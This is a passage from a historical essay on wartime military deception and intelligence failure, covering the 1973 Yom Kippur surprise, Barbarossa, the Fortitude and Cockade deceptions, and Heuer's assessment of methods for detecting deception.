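| 1 and 3 October | Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote that the Egyptian exercise might be a cover for war | His superior did not pass the reports on to Aman's headquarters |
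| 4 and 5 October | Soviet families began to leave Egypt and Syria, and aerial photographs showed an exceptional build-up by the canal | Elazar put the regular army on its highest alert, but Aman still rated war a low probability |
| Night of 5 October | Marwan told the head of the Mossad in London that war would begin the next day | The government began a large mobilisation of reserves the next morning |

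Marwan expected the attack at about sunset, but it came at about two in the afternoon on 6 October, Yom Kippur, when most reservists were still at home or on their way to their units. On the Golan Heights, Israel had fewer than 200 tanks against about 1,400 Syrian tanks.

In November the government appointed an inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. The Agranat Commission's first report, in April 1974, gave three main reasons for the failure. Aman had held on to the Conception after circumstances changed. It had promised the army, without a good basis, enough warning to mobilise the reserves. And in the days before the war it had misread many warning reports because it accepted that Egypt was holding an exercise and that Syria was deploying for defence.

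The commission recommended the removal of Elazar, Zeira and several other officers. It declined to judge the political responsibility of Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, which angered many Israelis. Meir resigned within days of the report.

According to testimony released decades later, Israel had secret listening devices in Egypt, which it reserved for an emergency. Elazar apparently believed they were operating in the days before the war and took their silence as reassurance. According to Bar-Joseph, Zeira had not fully activated them. If so, Elazar treated a lack of information as evidence that no attack was coming.

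### Did Egypt deceive Israel?

The best argument that the deception mattered is that Aman accepted its central story. Aman's analysts saw the troops and bridging equipment and explained them as an exercise. Earlier exercises and call-ups had made that explanation believable. If Egypt had moved the same forces to the canal for the first time in October 1973, Aman would have had much more trouble explaining them.

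Bar-Joseph nevertheless mostly blames Israel. He argues that its intelligence services collected enough information to see through the Egyptian deception, but that Zeira and a few senior analysts were too sure of themselves to use it. The timing fits his argument. The Conception began with true Egyptian documents and was well established before Sadat decided to fight, so Egypt's deceivers only had to maintain it for a few more weeks.

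Evidence from the Syrian front supports Bar-Joseph's argument. An Egyptian exercise could not explain the Syrian deployment, which Aman attributed instead to the air battle of 13 September. Neither Egypt nor Syria had planned that battle as a deception. The Israelis found their own reason to discount the evidence, as German analysts did when they dismissed the Soviet build-up in Belorussia.

Zeira later offered a different defence, that Marwan was a double agent who had helped to create the Conception and then gave his warning too late to be useful. The Mossad rejected this, and so does Bar-Joseph. Zeira's theory has a precedent in Garbo, whom the British allowed to warn Germany of the Normandy landing once the warning could do little harm. But Marwan's warning did real harm to Egypt's plan, because it gave Israel several extra hours to call up its reserves. Those hours mattered on the Golan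 Heights, where the first reservists arrived just in time to help stop the Syrians. If Egypt had wanted only to protect Marwan's reputation, it could have had him send the warning much later.

American intelligence missed the attack too. Heuer cites an internal review which found that American analysts had hastily compared each day's reports with the previous day's and never considered all the evidence together. This habit would favour an attacker who built up his forces gradually, whether or not he also staged exercises. The American failure only weakly supports the view that Egypt's deception was unnecessary, because the Americans saw the same exercises and also relied on Israeli assessments.

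Israel's own analysts made the mistake, and Egypt's exercises probably prolonged it. Nobody can say whether Aman would have changed its estimate a day or two earlier without the exercises. An extra day would have mattered, because Israel needed about that long to get its first large reserve formations to the front.

### Why both targets waited

In *Theory of Surprise*, Wirtz describes a paradox identified by the strategist Michael Handel. The riskier a plan is for the attacker, the less the victim expects it, which makes it safer to carry out. Stalin rightly thought a two-front war would be a blunder for Germany, but Hitler started one. Israel's analysts were right that Egypt could not defeat Israel without a stronger air force, but Sadat attacked to win a limited success that would restart diplomacy.

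In both countries, the reassuring belief rested on a sound judgement about what the enemy could gain from a full-scale war. The mistake was to assume that the enemy leader had made the same judgement or had the same aim. A deceiver can easily sustain such a belief because the target has good arguments for it.

The two beliefs were wrong for different reasons. The Conception had once been true, so Aman needed to notice that Egyptian policy had changed. Stalin had inferred from earlier crises that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before attacking, but Hitler had never promised one or made it a condition of war. Marwan's final warning prompted Israel's government to act within hours. No single agent could have prompted Moscow to act, because Stalin treated good agents as possible deceivers.

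Being unsure of an attack did not by itself justify waiting. Suppose that an attack without the reserves in place would cause avoidable losses 20 times as great as the expense of calling them up. Calling them up is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 20. A "low probability" of war in October 1973 could therefore still be high enough to justify mobilising. The false alarm in May made this harder to see, because the expense was visible and nobody could point to a loss it had prevented.

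Stalin's calculation was different because he thought mobilising could start the war. If he put the chance of an unprovoked attack at 5% and the chance that mobilisation would provoke one at 10%, waiting would look safer to him, even though an attack would be a catastrophe. More evidence of German strength could make him keener to avoid a provocation, so some warnings may have given him more reason to do nothing.

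## How intelligence services enlarged the deceptions aimed at them

Stalin and Israel's ministers learned most of what they knew about the enemy from their intelligence chiefs, who had careers, sources and earlier forecasts to protect. The German officers who ran agents in Britain or counted the divisions there had the same interests. An officer with such interests can make an enemy's false story more convincing, either by lying or by making an honest mistake that suits him.

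### The story of the doubled divisions

The best-known example concerns Colonel Alexis von Roenne, who headed Foreign Armies West, and Roger Michael, who ran its English section. Johnson tells the story most fully, in a popular history article adapted from his 2001 book *Righteous Deception*. Early in 1944 Michael noticed that the SD, the intelligence service of the SS, was halving his estimates of Allied strength before sending them to Hitler and the high command. He proposed doubling the estimates before the SD received them. Roenne refused at first but later agreed. The SD then stopped halving the estimates, and the high command received the doubled figures.

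Such a scheme works only while both offices keep it up. If a section counts 45 divisions and reports 90, an SD officer who halves the report restores the original count. If he stops, his leaders believe the enemy has twice as many divisions as the section counted, and each division that enemy agents invented is counted twice.

The two men supposedly had different motives. Johnson writes that Michael wanted Hitler to receive accurate figures, whereas Roenne secretly opposed Hitler and saw a chance to mislead him. Bowen's review of *Bodyguard of Lies* summarises Anthony Cave Brown's version, in which Roenne agreed only reluctantly and his assistant may have been a British agent.

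The evidence for either version is thin. Cave Brown relied mainly on interviews held decades later and on other people's books, and saw the declassified American records only when he had nearly finished writing. Johnson's article gives no references. Historians could not easily question Roenne or Michael. The Nazis hanged Roenne in October 1944, after the attempt on Hitler's life, and Michael went over to the Soviets after the war.

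Bowen introduces the story's consequences with "If true" and cites an objection by the German writer Gert Buchheit. Roenne worked at the army's high command, but according to Buchheit the estimates that influenced policy came from the armed forces high command, a separate body.

German records partly support Buchheit. The Canadian Army Headquarters Historical Section found that Hitler received information that never appeared in Foreign Armies West's reports. On 1 June an officer reporting to the armed forces high command thought disputes among the Allies made an early invasion unlikely. Four days later, Foreign Armies West dismissed talk of such disputes as an Allied trick. NDU Press (2021) reports that German estimates of the invasion force ranged from 10 divisions to 70. But Rommel's headquarters was still using a similarly inflated count in July, so Roenne's figures probably mattered more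 than Buchheit allowed.

### What the numbers show

If someone began doubling the German estimates early in 1944, the ratio of estimated to real divisions should have risen sharply. Tavares gives three pairs of figures, from the historians David Kahn and Michael Howard, that can be used to check this.

| Date and area | German estimate | Real divisions | Excess | Estimate divided by real number |
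|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1943, southern England | 34 | 23 | 11 | 1.48 |
| January 1944, Britain | 55 | 37 | 18 | 1.49 |
| May 1944, Britain | 79 | 52 | 27 | 1.52 |

The Germans overestimated by about half each time. They were already doing so in late 1943, before Michael is supposed to have made his proposal, and the proportion hardly changed afterwards.

Doubling is also hard to reconcile with the success of the British agents. Doubling the January estimate of 55, which already included many invented divisions, would have produced 110, and none of these writers gives a German figure that high. If the May estimate of 79 was a doubled figure, the original was about 40, which is 12 fewer than the real number. The analysts would then have had to overlook many real divisions while accepting invented ones.

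Johnson's figures look closer to a doubling, with a German total of 89 divisions against 45 real ones. But he says the branch's original estimate was 35, and doubling that gives only 70, so Roenne would have had to invent another 19. Foreign Armies West's report of 5 June adds up to only about 75. Writers also count the real divisions differently. Tavares elsewhere gives 44, probably because he counts only those available for the invasion. Comparing the highest German figure with the lowest Allied one makes the error look closer to a doubling than it was.

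### How much came from the British

In May the Germans counted 27 divisions too many. MI5's account of Patton's army group includes 11 non-existent divisions. Tavares names two more in the false army in Scotland, the American 55th and the British 58th. If the Germans accepted all 13, these inventions account for nearly half of the excess.

The British share was probably larger, because earlier deceptions had also planted false units. The Germans already believed in 11 imaginary divisions in southern England by late 1943, months before the radio traffic for Patton's army group began in April. Some of these 11 may be among the 13, so adding the two figures could count some divisions twice.

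German analysts enlarged their total of Allied divisions by filling gaps, as they did around the American corps they placed near Folkestone. They also credited Canada with eight divisions in Britain, although only three were there. German maps from 28 May and 6 June marked those three as definitely identified and the other five as tentative, believed to be Canadian, or of unknown location. The records do not show whether the five came from a British agent, a misread radio signal or a German guess, but someone counted these uncertain divisions in the total.

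If the Germans accepted every division the British invented, those account for at least 13 of the 27. German guesswork probably added a few, but nobody can say with confidence how many of the rest came from each source. An officer who counts too few divisions may take the blame for a surprise attack, whereas one who counts too many seldom gets into trouble. That alone could lead officers to include doubtful divisions, without any plot to inflate the count.

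An Allied paper written soon after the war, which History Commons reproduces in part, gives most of the credit to the British. It concludes that the Germans fought the battle of Normandy largely on information from two agents, presumably Garbo and Brutus. It also reports that Jodl, under interrogation, still seemed to think the divisions in southeast England had been real, so if Roenne did invent divisions, Jodl apparently never found out.

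### Whether Roenne was lying

Roenne's opposition to Hitler gave him a motive to lie, but it is not evidence that he did. Ben Macintyre, in his book on Mincemeat, suggests that Roenne may also have vouched for the captured letters without believing them. But a saboteur and an honest analyst whom the British had deceived would have sent many of the same reports.

Johnson describes one such report, a memorandum in which Roenne defended a double agent codenamed Tricycle after a German officer questioned the agent's value. Roenne wrote that Tricycle's details of 23 large formations confirmed the branch's own estimates. Johnson thinks Roenne was deliberately protecting a false source. But the branch's estimates came partly from other double agents, so Tricycle's report did agree with them. Roenne may simply have mistaken agreement between false British reports for independent confirmation.

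Other reports from his branch are hard to explain as sabotage. In late May it noted how few troops there were near the harbours of eastern Scotland and concluded that the Allies were not planning a large expedition to Norway. This conclusion was correct and contradicted a threat the Allies had worked hard to create. The branch also repeatedly warned that the invasion could come at any moment. An officer trying to help the Allies would have done better to encourage the rumours of a postponement.

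The simplest explanation is that Roenne's branch made an honest mistake, caused largely by British agents. Roenne may have accepted doubtful reports more readily because he wanted Germany to lose, but the surviving figures can be explained without assuming that he did.

### Garbo's controllers in Madrid

The evidence of self-interest is stronger for the German officers who handled Garbo. Karl-Erich Kühlenthal, his controller in Madrid, owed much of his standing in the Abwehr to Garbo's reports. Macintyre adds that Kühlenthal had a Jewish grandmother, so losing his post could have been dangerous as well as embarrassing.

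Coldspur quotes two historians, Michael Howard and David Kenyon, who think Abwehr officers abroad sent in reports partly to justify their posts. Kenyon adds that their stations did little to assess what agents told them. The Abwehr's chief, Admiral Canaris, also benefited from the flow of reports. In February 1944 he reportedly boasted of receiving 30 to 40 a day from inside England.

Garbo's long message of 9 June should have made Kühlenthal suspicious. It took 122 minutes to transmit, when Britain was telling its own agents in occupied Europe to stay on the air for less than five. The transmitter, which Garbo had told the Germans was powerful, sent at 100 watts. The British should have been able to locate such a signal easily and arrest the operator. An uninterrupted transmission of that length was therefore much more likely if the British controlled Garbo than if he was genuine.

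Kühlenthal recommended him for the Iron Cross. According to Kahn, the Germans took the message's length as a sign of its importance, since an agent would risk such a long transmission only for something urgent. That explanation would have made sense if the police had caught him after one long message, but it does not explain why he was still free to send the next one.

None of this shows that Kühlenthal knowingly passed on false reports. Tavares describes a postwar meeting at which the former controller told Garbo that the Abwehr had believed in him to the end and thought him a "superman". The controller no longer had a job to protect, so he was probably sincere. His interests seem to have made him incurious rather than dishonest. If he had investigated Garbo and found nothing, he would have gained little, and if he had exposed him, he would have lost his best source.

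Officers with less at stake were sometimes more skeptical. Bowen writes that many junior members of German intelligence doubted particular parts of the Allied story, but their seniors accepted the general picture. Senior officers are more likely to accept a false picture when a station forwards its agents' claims without the doubts about them.

### Golikov's report of 20 March 1941

Filipp Golikov, who headed Soviet military intelligence as Germany prepared to invade, had more to fear than Kühlenthal. His predecessor had lost the post after telling Stalin unwelcome things.

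On 20 March 1941 Golikov sent the Soviet leadership a survey of what his agents had reported about German plans. One item, which described three German army groups attacking towards Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev, was close to the real plan. But Golikov concluded that Germany would most probably attack only after it had defeated Britain or made peace with it. He advised his readers to treat rumours and documents about war being inevitable that spring as disinformation from British, or perhaps even German, intelligence.

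Golikov included the facts in this report, but in his conclusion he told readers to disregard the most important ones. A leader who already expected Hitler to deal with Britain first could take the report as confirmation, and each new warning as further evidence of a British plot.

His later reports were similar. On 5 May he reported that German divisions near the border had risen from 70 to 107 in two months, a clear sign of danger. But on 31 May he placed 122 to 126 German divisions against Britain, about as many as he placed against the Soviet Union. Germany had only about 60 divisions outside the eastern front. The mistake made the eastern build-up look like half of a balanced deployment and supported the German story that Britain was still the main enemy.

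The overcount could have been an honest error, because the Germans were trying hard to make an invasion of Britain look likely. The conclusions are more suspicious. The Soviet historian Viktor Anfilov wrote that when he asked Golikov about them in the 1960s, Golikov replied that he had been afraid of Stalin, and that he and his colleagues had adjusted their conclusions to Stalin's opinion. This is the closest to a confession in any of these cases, but it comes from Anfilov's recollection, and by then Golikov had good reason to blame Stalin.

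Golikov may also have believed part of what he wrote, since British analysts, who had no reason to fear Stalin, made a similar mistake for most of that spring. But fear best explains why he kept offering reassurance as the evidence grew stronger. He survived and eventually became a marshal.

### Zeira and the silent devices

In October 1973 Eli Zeira controlled Israel's emergency listening devices in Egypt, which Israelis called the "special means". Switching them on carried some risk that the Egyptians would find them. In the days before the war, intelligence officers asked him to switch them on, but according to Bar-Joseph he refused to do so fully because he thought war unlikely.

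That decision was at least defensible. Bar-Joseph uses testimony to the Agranat Commission to make a more serious charge, that when Zeira's superiors, Elazar and Dayan, asked about the devices, his answers left them believing that the devices were working and had picked up nothing alarming. Zeira denied misleading anyone.

Suppose Elazar thinks there is a 20% chance of war, or odds of 1 to 4. He believes that working devices would stay silent 20% of the time if an attack were coming and 95% of the time if it were not. Silence would then be 4.75 times as likely in peace, so if he thinks the devices are on, it lowers his odds to 1 to 19, or 5%. But devices that are switched off are silent whether or not an attack is coming, so their silence should leave his estimate at 20%.

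In the earlier example, calling up the reserves was worthwhile if the chance of an attack was above 1 in 20. False assurance about the devices could therefore lower a commander's estimate to exactly 1 in 20, where mobilising no longer seemed worth the expense, even though nobody had given him a false report about Egypt.

Whether Zeira lied depends on his exact words and on what he thought his superiors were asking. An officer might truthfully say that equipment was in order when it was ready but switched off. But if Zeira knew that Elazar was relying on the lack of warnings from the equipment, failing to correct him was deliberate deception. For a few more days, no one seriously challenged Zeira's estimate that war was unlikely. Any benefit to him was brief, because he lost his post when the estimate proved wrong.

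### What the deceivers knew

The British knew a good deal about the weaknesses of German intelligence, and they adapted their deceptions to German errors. According to Tavares, the British learned from decrypts that the Germans believed there was a full British army in the north, with an American corps attached. Garbo's network then reported an army headquarters in Edinburgh, and other agents reported the American units.

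The deceivers could see what the Germans believed, but not always why. There is no good evidence that they knew of any doubling in Roenne's branch. Cave Brown suggested that Michael was their agent, in which case they would have known, but Roger Hesketh's history of Fortitude makes that unlikely. Hesketh, one of the deceivers, wrote it between 1945 and 1948, working from German documents. He was astonished that men in such responsible positions could have been "so fatally misled on such slender evidence". John Masterman, who chaired the Twenty Committee, was puzzled too, and refused to accept that the British had simply been very clever and the Germans very stupid.

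The German deceivers of 1941 and the Egyptian planners of 1973 probably knew even less. German officials could guess that Stalin's subordinates were afraid of him, but nothing suggests they read Golikov's reports. If the Egyptians had known about the listening devices, they would presumably have removed them or used them to send reassuring messages. The Egyptians were lucky that Zeira left the devices switched off.

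## Deceptions that failed

Most of the deceptions described so far worked, and most of them built on something the target already believed. This doesn't show that they worked because of those beliefs, since failed deceptions may have built on existing beliefs just as often. The CIA's researchers found only eight failures among 131 cases, too few to settle the question by counting, so it helps to examine individual failures. If Magruder's principle explains these failures, the targets should usually have had no belief that the deceiver could use.

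### Operation Starkey, 1943

The Allies could not invade France in 1943, but they wanted the Germans to expect an invasion. Their plan, Operation Cockade, had three parts. Starkey threatened a landing near Boulogne in early September, Wadham an American landing at Brest later that month, and Tindall a landing at Stavanger in Norway. The planners wanted to keep German troops in the west while the Allies fought in the Mediterranean and the Soviets in the east. They also hoped the Starkey fleet would draw the German air force into a large battle over the Channel, as the raid on Dieppe had done in 1942.

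In a chapter of *Strategic and Operational Deception in the Second World War* (Handel, 1987), John Campbell describes how Starkey's planners failed to get most of the forces they asked for. They wanted two old battleships to bombard the German coastal guns, but the Admiralty refused to risk them for a bluff. They also asked for about 6,000 heavy-bomber sorties, a request that Sir Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, mocked. According to Bacon, the American general Ira Eaker persuaded his superiors to cut his share from 2,300 heavy-bomber sorties to 300, though his crews eventually flew 1,841 bomber sorties. Landing craft were also short because the invasion of Sicily had taken so many. The Allies could display only about 500, roughly a tenth of the fleet that went to Sicily, and 175 of those were dummies.

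The planners also made the invasion less realistic because they hoped for an air battle. They timed the fleet to approach in late morning so that German pilots would have time to react, and they left the German radar alone. A real invasion force would have arrived earlier and attacked the radar first.

On 9 September the ships came within 16 miles of the French coast and turned round. German observers seem to have noticed them only as they left. The Allies landed at Salerno in Italy the same day, and Hitler's staff were watching the Mediterranean.

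The German records that Campbell quotes show that Rundstedt was sceptical of an Allied invasion at Boulogne, although Bacon writes that he, unlike the German high command, believed in it. In early September agents' reports from London, some of them probably Garbo's, described minesweepers at Dover and landing craft arriving there and at Folkestone. On 6 September Rundstedt found this so overdone that he suspected the Allies of distracting him from Normandy or the German North Sea coast. He had also noticed that the air attacks in August were too light for a full invasion. He did think a raid on the launching sites behind Calais was possible.

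Operation Starkey, a feigned threat to Boulogne, failed to keep German divisions from leaving France. Bacon counts ten that left for other theatres. Campbell counts seven that Rundstedt released for a possible move into Italy, before the Allies had assembled much on the English coast for him to see. Hitler expected Italy to collapse, so he might have moved them even if he had taken the threat seriously.

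The operation had one small success. The historian Klaus-Jürgen Müller, writing in the same book, found that on 18 August Hitler sent the 25th Panzer Division to the Pas de Calais, partly because of reports that Allied troops were gathering in southern England. The division came from Norway, where Tindall, another part of Cockade, was supposed to hold it.

Campbell thinks Starkey failed mainly because the Germans did not expect a cross-Channel invasion in 1943. They did expect the eventual invasion to come near Calais, and Starkey threatened Boulogne, a short way down the coast. It agreed with their belief about the place but contradicted their belief about the date, so a researcher filling in the CIA's table could reasonably have put it in either row.

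### Ironside and the threat to Bordeaux

Operation Ironside, in May and June 1944, threatened a landing near Bordeaux to hold two German mobile divisions in southwest France after the Normandy landing. The plan built on German commanders' existing worry about the Bay of Biscay, which intercepted messages had revealed in January. In February German forces there practised repelling an invasion.

The deceivers used only double agents, with no ships, dummy landing craft or bombing raids to support the story, and Bordeaux was beyond the range of fighters based in Britain. One agent, Elvira Chaudoir, sent a telegram asking for £50 quickly because she needed a dentist. In the code she had agreed with the Germans, the sum stood for the landing place, the dentist meant she was certain, and "quickly" meant within a month.

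The Twenty Committee, which supervised the double agents' reports, was reluctant to risk its best agents on a story it found so unlikely. Garbo forwarded a report about Bordeaux, but attributed it to an imaginary sub-agent whom he had already described as unreliable. The agents also expressed some doubt in most of the other messages.

This caution protected the agents but weakened the deception. Suppose a German analyst thought a landing at Bordeaux had a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9. If each planted report multiplied his odds by 3, as in the earlier worked example, five reports would make him 96% sure. If each hedged report multiplied them by only 1.2, five would make him about 22% sure.

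German intelligence dismissed the rumours spread by Operation Ironside, a 1944 deception that threatened an Allied landing near Bordeaux, as minor cover operations. The 17th SS Panzergrenadier Division left for Normandy, though a few days later than it might have, and the 11th Panzer Division stayed. John Masterman, who chaired the Twenty Committee that oversaw Britain's double agents, gave Ironside part of the credit for the delay. The historian Michael Howard found no evidence that any German took the threat seriously. The Germans also had good reason to keep a division in southern France, where the Allies landed in August.

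### The garrison of Norway

Fortitude North, the fake threat to Norway in the spring of 1944, matched an older and much stronger German fear. Its imaginary Fourth Army in Scotland had eight divisions and 250,000 men, according to Bacon. The historian Charles Cruickshank concluded that the deception achieved its purpose, because the Germans kept a large garrison in Norway. Müller disagreed after studying the German high command's war diary.

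He traces Hitler's fear to a real British raid on the Lofoten Islands on 4 March 1941, in which the Germans lost ten ships and the British took more than 100 prisoners. Three weeks later Hitler ordered stronger defences, and by June four more divisions had joined the seven already in Norway. The British raided the coast again in December. Gunnar Hatlehol, a historian quoted in Science Norway's *Hitler was likely tricked into building 300 coastal forts*, says the whole garrison then grew from 170,000 men to 283,000 by September 1942. Most of the build-up therefore happened well before Fortitude North began.

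The British had also tried an earlier deception about Norway, Plan Omnibus. Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System*, recalls that double agents reported Norwegian refugees, special training in Scotland and appeals for fishermen who knew the coast. The Germans were interested enough to offer two of the agents a bonus of £500 for more exact information. But Masterman thought the plan could not have been fully effective without supporting troop movements that were real. Müller gives much more weight to the Lofoten raid.

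Fortitude North does not seem to have increased Hitler's fear of an invasion of Norway, since the German garrison there neither grew in 1944 nor kept its best units. Müller counts 13 divisions in October 1943, 13 in May 1944 and ten in September. Only one new division arrived between October and May, and it replaced another. In May, with the deception under way, the Germans sent their only armoured division in Norway to Denmark. Two infantry divisions left in June and July.

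The deception may have affected German estimates. In April 1944 Foreign Armies West could not rule out an attack on Norway, because it thought the Allies had reinforced Scotland and Iceland, but it still expected the main invasion in the west. Without the deception the Germans might have withdrawn a few more troops from Norway. However, the size of the garrison is much stronger evidence of Hitler's fear in 1941 than of the effect of anything the Allies did in 1944.

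Keeping these troops in Norway also helped the Allies less than the number of divisions suggests. *Wehrmacht in Norway* describes several of the divisions as improvised headquarters for fortress battalions and coastal batteries. Few such troops could have fought a mobile battle in France.

### Two failures of a different kind

In Camilla, Dudley Clarke's first major deception, the Italians in East Africa believed Wavell's false story but moved the wrong way. According to *Dudley Clarke*, they withdrew into Eritrea, where the British meant to attack. They evidently preferred giving up ground in the south to fighting for it. Clarke concluded that a deceiver should start from what he wants the enemy to do. To predict how the enemy will react, he needs to know how much the enemy values the threatened place, as well as whether the enemy expects an attack there.

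MI5 deliberately ran one double agent, whom *Double cross* names as Scruffy, so badly that the Abwehr should have noticed the British controlled him. The British hoped the Germans would then expect other controlled agents to be just as clumsy. The Germans went on trusting him, and Heuer uses the case as his most extreme example of the power of preconceptions.

T. A. Robertson, who headed the MI5 section that ran the double agents, came to suspect that some German officers had understood the clues and ignored them. Masterman, who had evidence from after the war, wrote that some Abwehr officers disregarded their suspicions because they would rather have disloyal agents than none. An officer who saw through Scruffy might also have kept writing to him to hide from the British that he knew. The Abwehr's continued use of Scruffy is therefore weak evidence that all its officers believed in him.

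### Why they failed

| Deception | Did the target already believe something that suited the story? | Other likely causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starkey, 1943 | Yes about the place, no about the date | Too few ships and bombers, and a more urgent crisis in Italy |
| Wadham, 1943 | Little sign of it | No fighter cover for the supposed landing, and almost no visible forces |
| Ironside, 1944 | Yes, a moderate worry | No fighter cover, no visible forces, and hedged reports |
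| Fortitude North, 1944 | Yes, a strong fear | German intelligence expected the main invasion farther south |
| Camilla, 1941 | Unclear, but the Italians accepted the story | The British misjudged how the Italians would react |
| Discrediting Scruffy | No, the Germans trusted him | His German handlers gained from keeping him |

Some of these deceptions failed because the enemy did not already believe what they suggested, but that does not explain the failure of Ironside or Fortitude North. Starkey and Wadham had that problem and also lacked the means to look real. Starkey also had to compete with reports the British did not control. On 1 September a source codenamed Josephine told the Germans, correctly, that the Allies would attempt nothing decisive in France before the spring of 1944. The Germans received so many conflicting reports that summer that it is hard to say how much this one mattered.

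Weak methods of deception seem to better explain why the invasion threats failed. In June 1942, when no formal deception plan was in operation, German aircraft photographed an unusual number of small craft on the English south coast. On 9 July Hitler ordered stronger defences in the west, and reinforcements came from Russia. In late October 1943, only weeks after Starkey, the Germans learned that landing craft were moving from the Mediterranean to Britain, and they had their most serious invasion alarm of the year. Campbell stresses that agents' messages played no part in that alarm.

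These alarms suggest that the Germans could quickly start to fear an invasion when they saw the vessels for one. In September 1943 they had few good photographs, partly because they made little effort to get them, and the Allies had fighters to keep German aircraft away. The deceivers considered letting one through but decided against it, because an enemy who never intercepts reconnaissance flights looks suspicious.

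Still, a deceiver whose story fits the enemy's expectations may need less physical evidence. The dummy landing craft of 1944 made little impression on German intelligence, but Fortitude South succeeded anyway. By then the Germans were sure an invasion was coming, and they could see a real fleet in the southern ports. It is impossible to say how much of the difference from Starkey came from German beliefs and how much from the real ships.

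Two deceptions from 1917 make a fairer test, because one general tried both on the same enemy within a few months. Edmund Allenby, the British commander in Palestine, wanted to keep four or five Turkish divisions in northern Syria. His men set up camps on Cyprus, sent false radio messages and negotiated for large supplies of food, to suggest an invasion from the sea. The Turks sent a reconnaissance flight over the island and apparently decided there was no threat. Allenby also wanted the Turks to expect his main attack at Gaza while he prepared to attack Beersheba. His intelligence officer dropped a haversack of false papers for a Turkish patrol to find, and this deception worked.

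Handel points out that the Turks already thought Gaza the most likely target, whereas they did not expect an invasion of Syria. But he also says that Allenby lacked the time and troops to make the threat from Cyprus convincing. At Gaza, Allenby had a real army facing the Turks.

A target who thinks an attack unlikely needs stronger evidence before he will prepare for it, so existing beliefs and visible forces can partly substitute for each other. The failures support Magruder's principle in that limited sense. They do not show that the lack of an existing belief was the usual cause of failure, because in most of them the deceivers also showed too few forces to carry out the attack they wanted the enemy to fear.

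### Creating a new belief

Deceivers sometimes persuaded an enemy of something new. In early 1941 Britain's Air Ministry wanted German bombers to attack airfields, which were better defended, instead of towns and factories. Masterman describes a folder of false committee papers, supposedly stolen from a ministry, that exaggerated the damage to British airfields. After several failed attempts, a double agent, G.W., delivered the folder through the Spanish embassy. In a file dated 20 August 1941, the German Air Ministry accepted the papers and called the airfields of southeast England the "Achilles heel" of the RAF.

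The British needed detailed documents, a believable theft and a trusted agent to get that far. The German staff were also comparing the damage reports with their own records of the raids, so a careless invention could have exposed the whole folder as fake. The idea was not completely new to the Germans, who had attacked British airfields heavily in 1940. Masterman could not tell whether the papers changed where any bombs fell.

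The inflated count of Allied divisions is a better example. Bacon reports that Cockade left the Germans believing there were 51 divisions in Britain when there were only 17. The figure of 17 looks too low, since Tavares gives 23 in southern England alone in late 1943, but the Germans were certainly counting many divisions that did not exist. They believed in these divisions even though they had ignored the fake invasion staged by the same deceivers.

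The fictitious divisions were easier to believe in than the invasion. German aircraft could check the Channel ports for the ships an invasion needed, but a fictitious division could be placed in a camp far inland. The Germans also had strong reasons to doubt an invasion that year, whereas they had no reliable count of divisions to compare with the false one. The deceivers could also add units gradually over months, without requiring an immediate decision from anyone in Berlin.

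Even this method could start from an existing fear. Clarke invented a brigade of parachutists, his first imaginary unit in the Middle East, because the enemy was already nervous about British airborne troops.

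## Methods for detecting deception and how they have fared

A target can't count on the deceiver having too few ships or misjudging the story it tells. Heuer examined three common proposals for catching deception: collecting more intelligence, being more alert to trickery, and giving more weight to signs that an enemy is preparing to attack. He doubted that any would help much and thought no method would do more than reduce the danger.

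### The remedies Heuer doubted

The United States had relied on better collection for years. Its new technical systems helped it answer narrow questions accurately but did little to improve estimates of what foreign leaders intended. Extra reports also tend to make an analyst more confident in the view he already holds, as happened in the experiment with racing handicappers. Heuer thought more collection would mostly bring in ambiguous reports, so he wanted any defence against deception to start with analysis.

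Greater alertness to deception can make matters worse. A magician uses the audience's alertness to control where people look. An analyst who considers deception for the first time may notice something useful, but further suspicion mostly makes him doubt all his evidence and rely more on what he already believed. If he then decides that some reports must be plants, he will almost certainly pick the ones that contradict his beliefs, which are the accurate ones when a deceiver is exploiting his preconceptions. German analysts did this in June 1944 when they dismissed the Soviet build-up in Belorussia as a deception.

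A suspicion of deception is also hard to disprove, because an analyst can make almost any evidence fit it. When an enemy does something puzzling because of a blunder or a disobeyed order, a plot explains it more neatly than the truth does. According to Heuer, the CIA had this problem when it tried to decide whether Yuri Nosenko, an apparent defector from Soviet intelligence, was genuine.

Abraham Ben-Zvi proposed the third remedy in 1976, after studying five surprise attacks: Pearl Harbor, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, China's intervention in Korea, its attack on India in 1962, and the Arab attack on Israel in 1973. Each time, the victim had specific signs of an attack but discounted them because they conflicted with broad assumptions about what the enemy wanted. Ben-Zvi therefore advised analysts to give such signs more weight. Heuer thought this might well be good advice, but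 pointed out that Ben-Zvi had not looked at cases in which officials correctly dismissed alarming signs as bluff or manoeuvres.

Some invented numbers show why those cases matter. Suppose an army masses near a border 200 times and attacks on ten of those occasions. Alarming signs appear before nine of the ten attacks, but also during 38 of the 190 harmless build-ups. A government that responds to every alarm will catch nine attacks and mobilise 38 times for nothing. This policy could still be worthwhile if defending unprepared is 20 times as harmful as mobilising. But about four alarms in five would be false, and few governments would keep responding for long.

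### Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem

Heuer also worried about analysts who see deception where there is none. His example is from November 1977, after President Sadat of Egypt said he was willing to go to Jerusalem, when Israeli military intelligence judged that the offer was most likely a trick to hide preparations for an attack. The chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, gave a similar warning in a newspaper interview. JTA's *Begin Offers Sadat Choice of Two Dates to Address the Knesset*, a news agency report from before the visit, describes the defence minister, Ezer Weizman, as furious that Gur had not consulted him.

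Sadat landed on 19 November and spoke to the Israeli parliament about peace. The two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979.

Israel's generals were more divided than the estimate suggests, at least after Sadat arrived. The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Ministry reveals new details on Sadat's historic visit to Israel* describes a General Staff meeting a few days later, at which they argued over whether the trip was a brilliant trick or a sincere offer. Shlomo Gazit, the head of military intelligence, had wondered whether the visit was a deception, but he called Sadat brave and reported that Egyptians fully supported him. Gur remained sceptical and reported an order to prepare for war. According to *Sadat visit in Israel*, from Israel's Ministry of Defense, the order applied to the units that looked after the army's reserve stores.

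Their suspicion was understandable, because Egypt had launched a surprise attack on them only four years earlier. An enemy planning another attack might also talk about peace, so the offer alone was weak evidence that Sadat was sincere.

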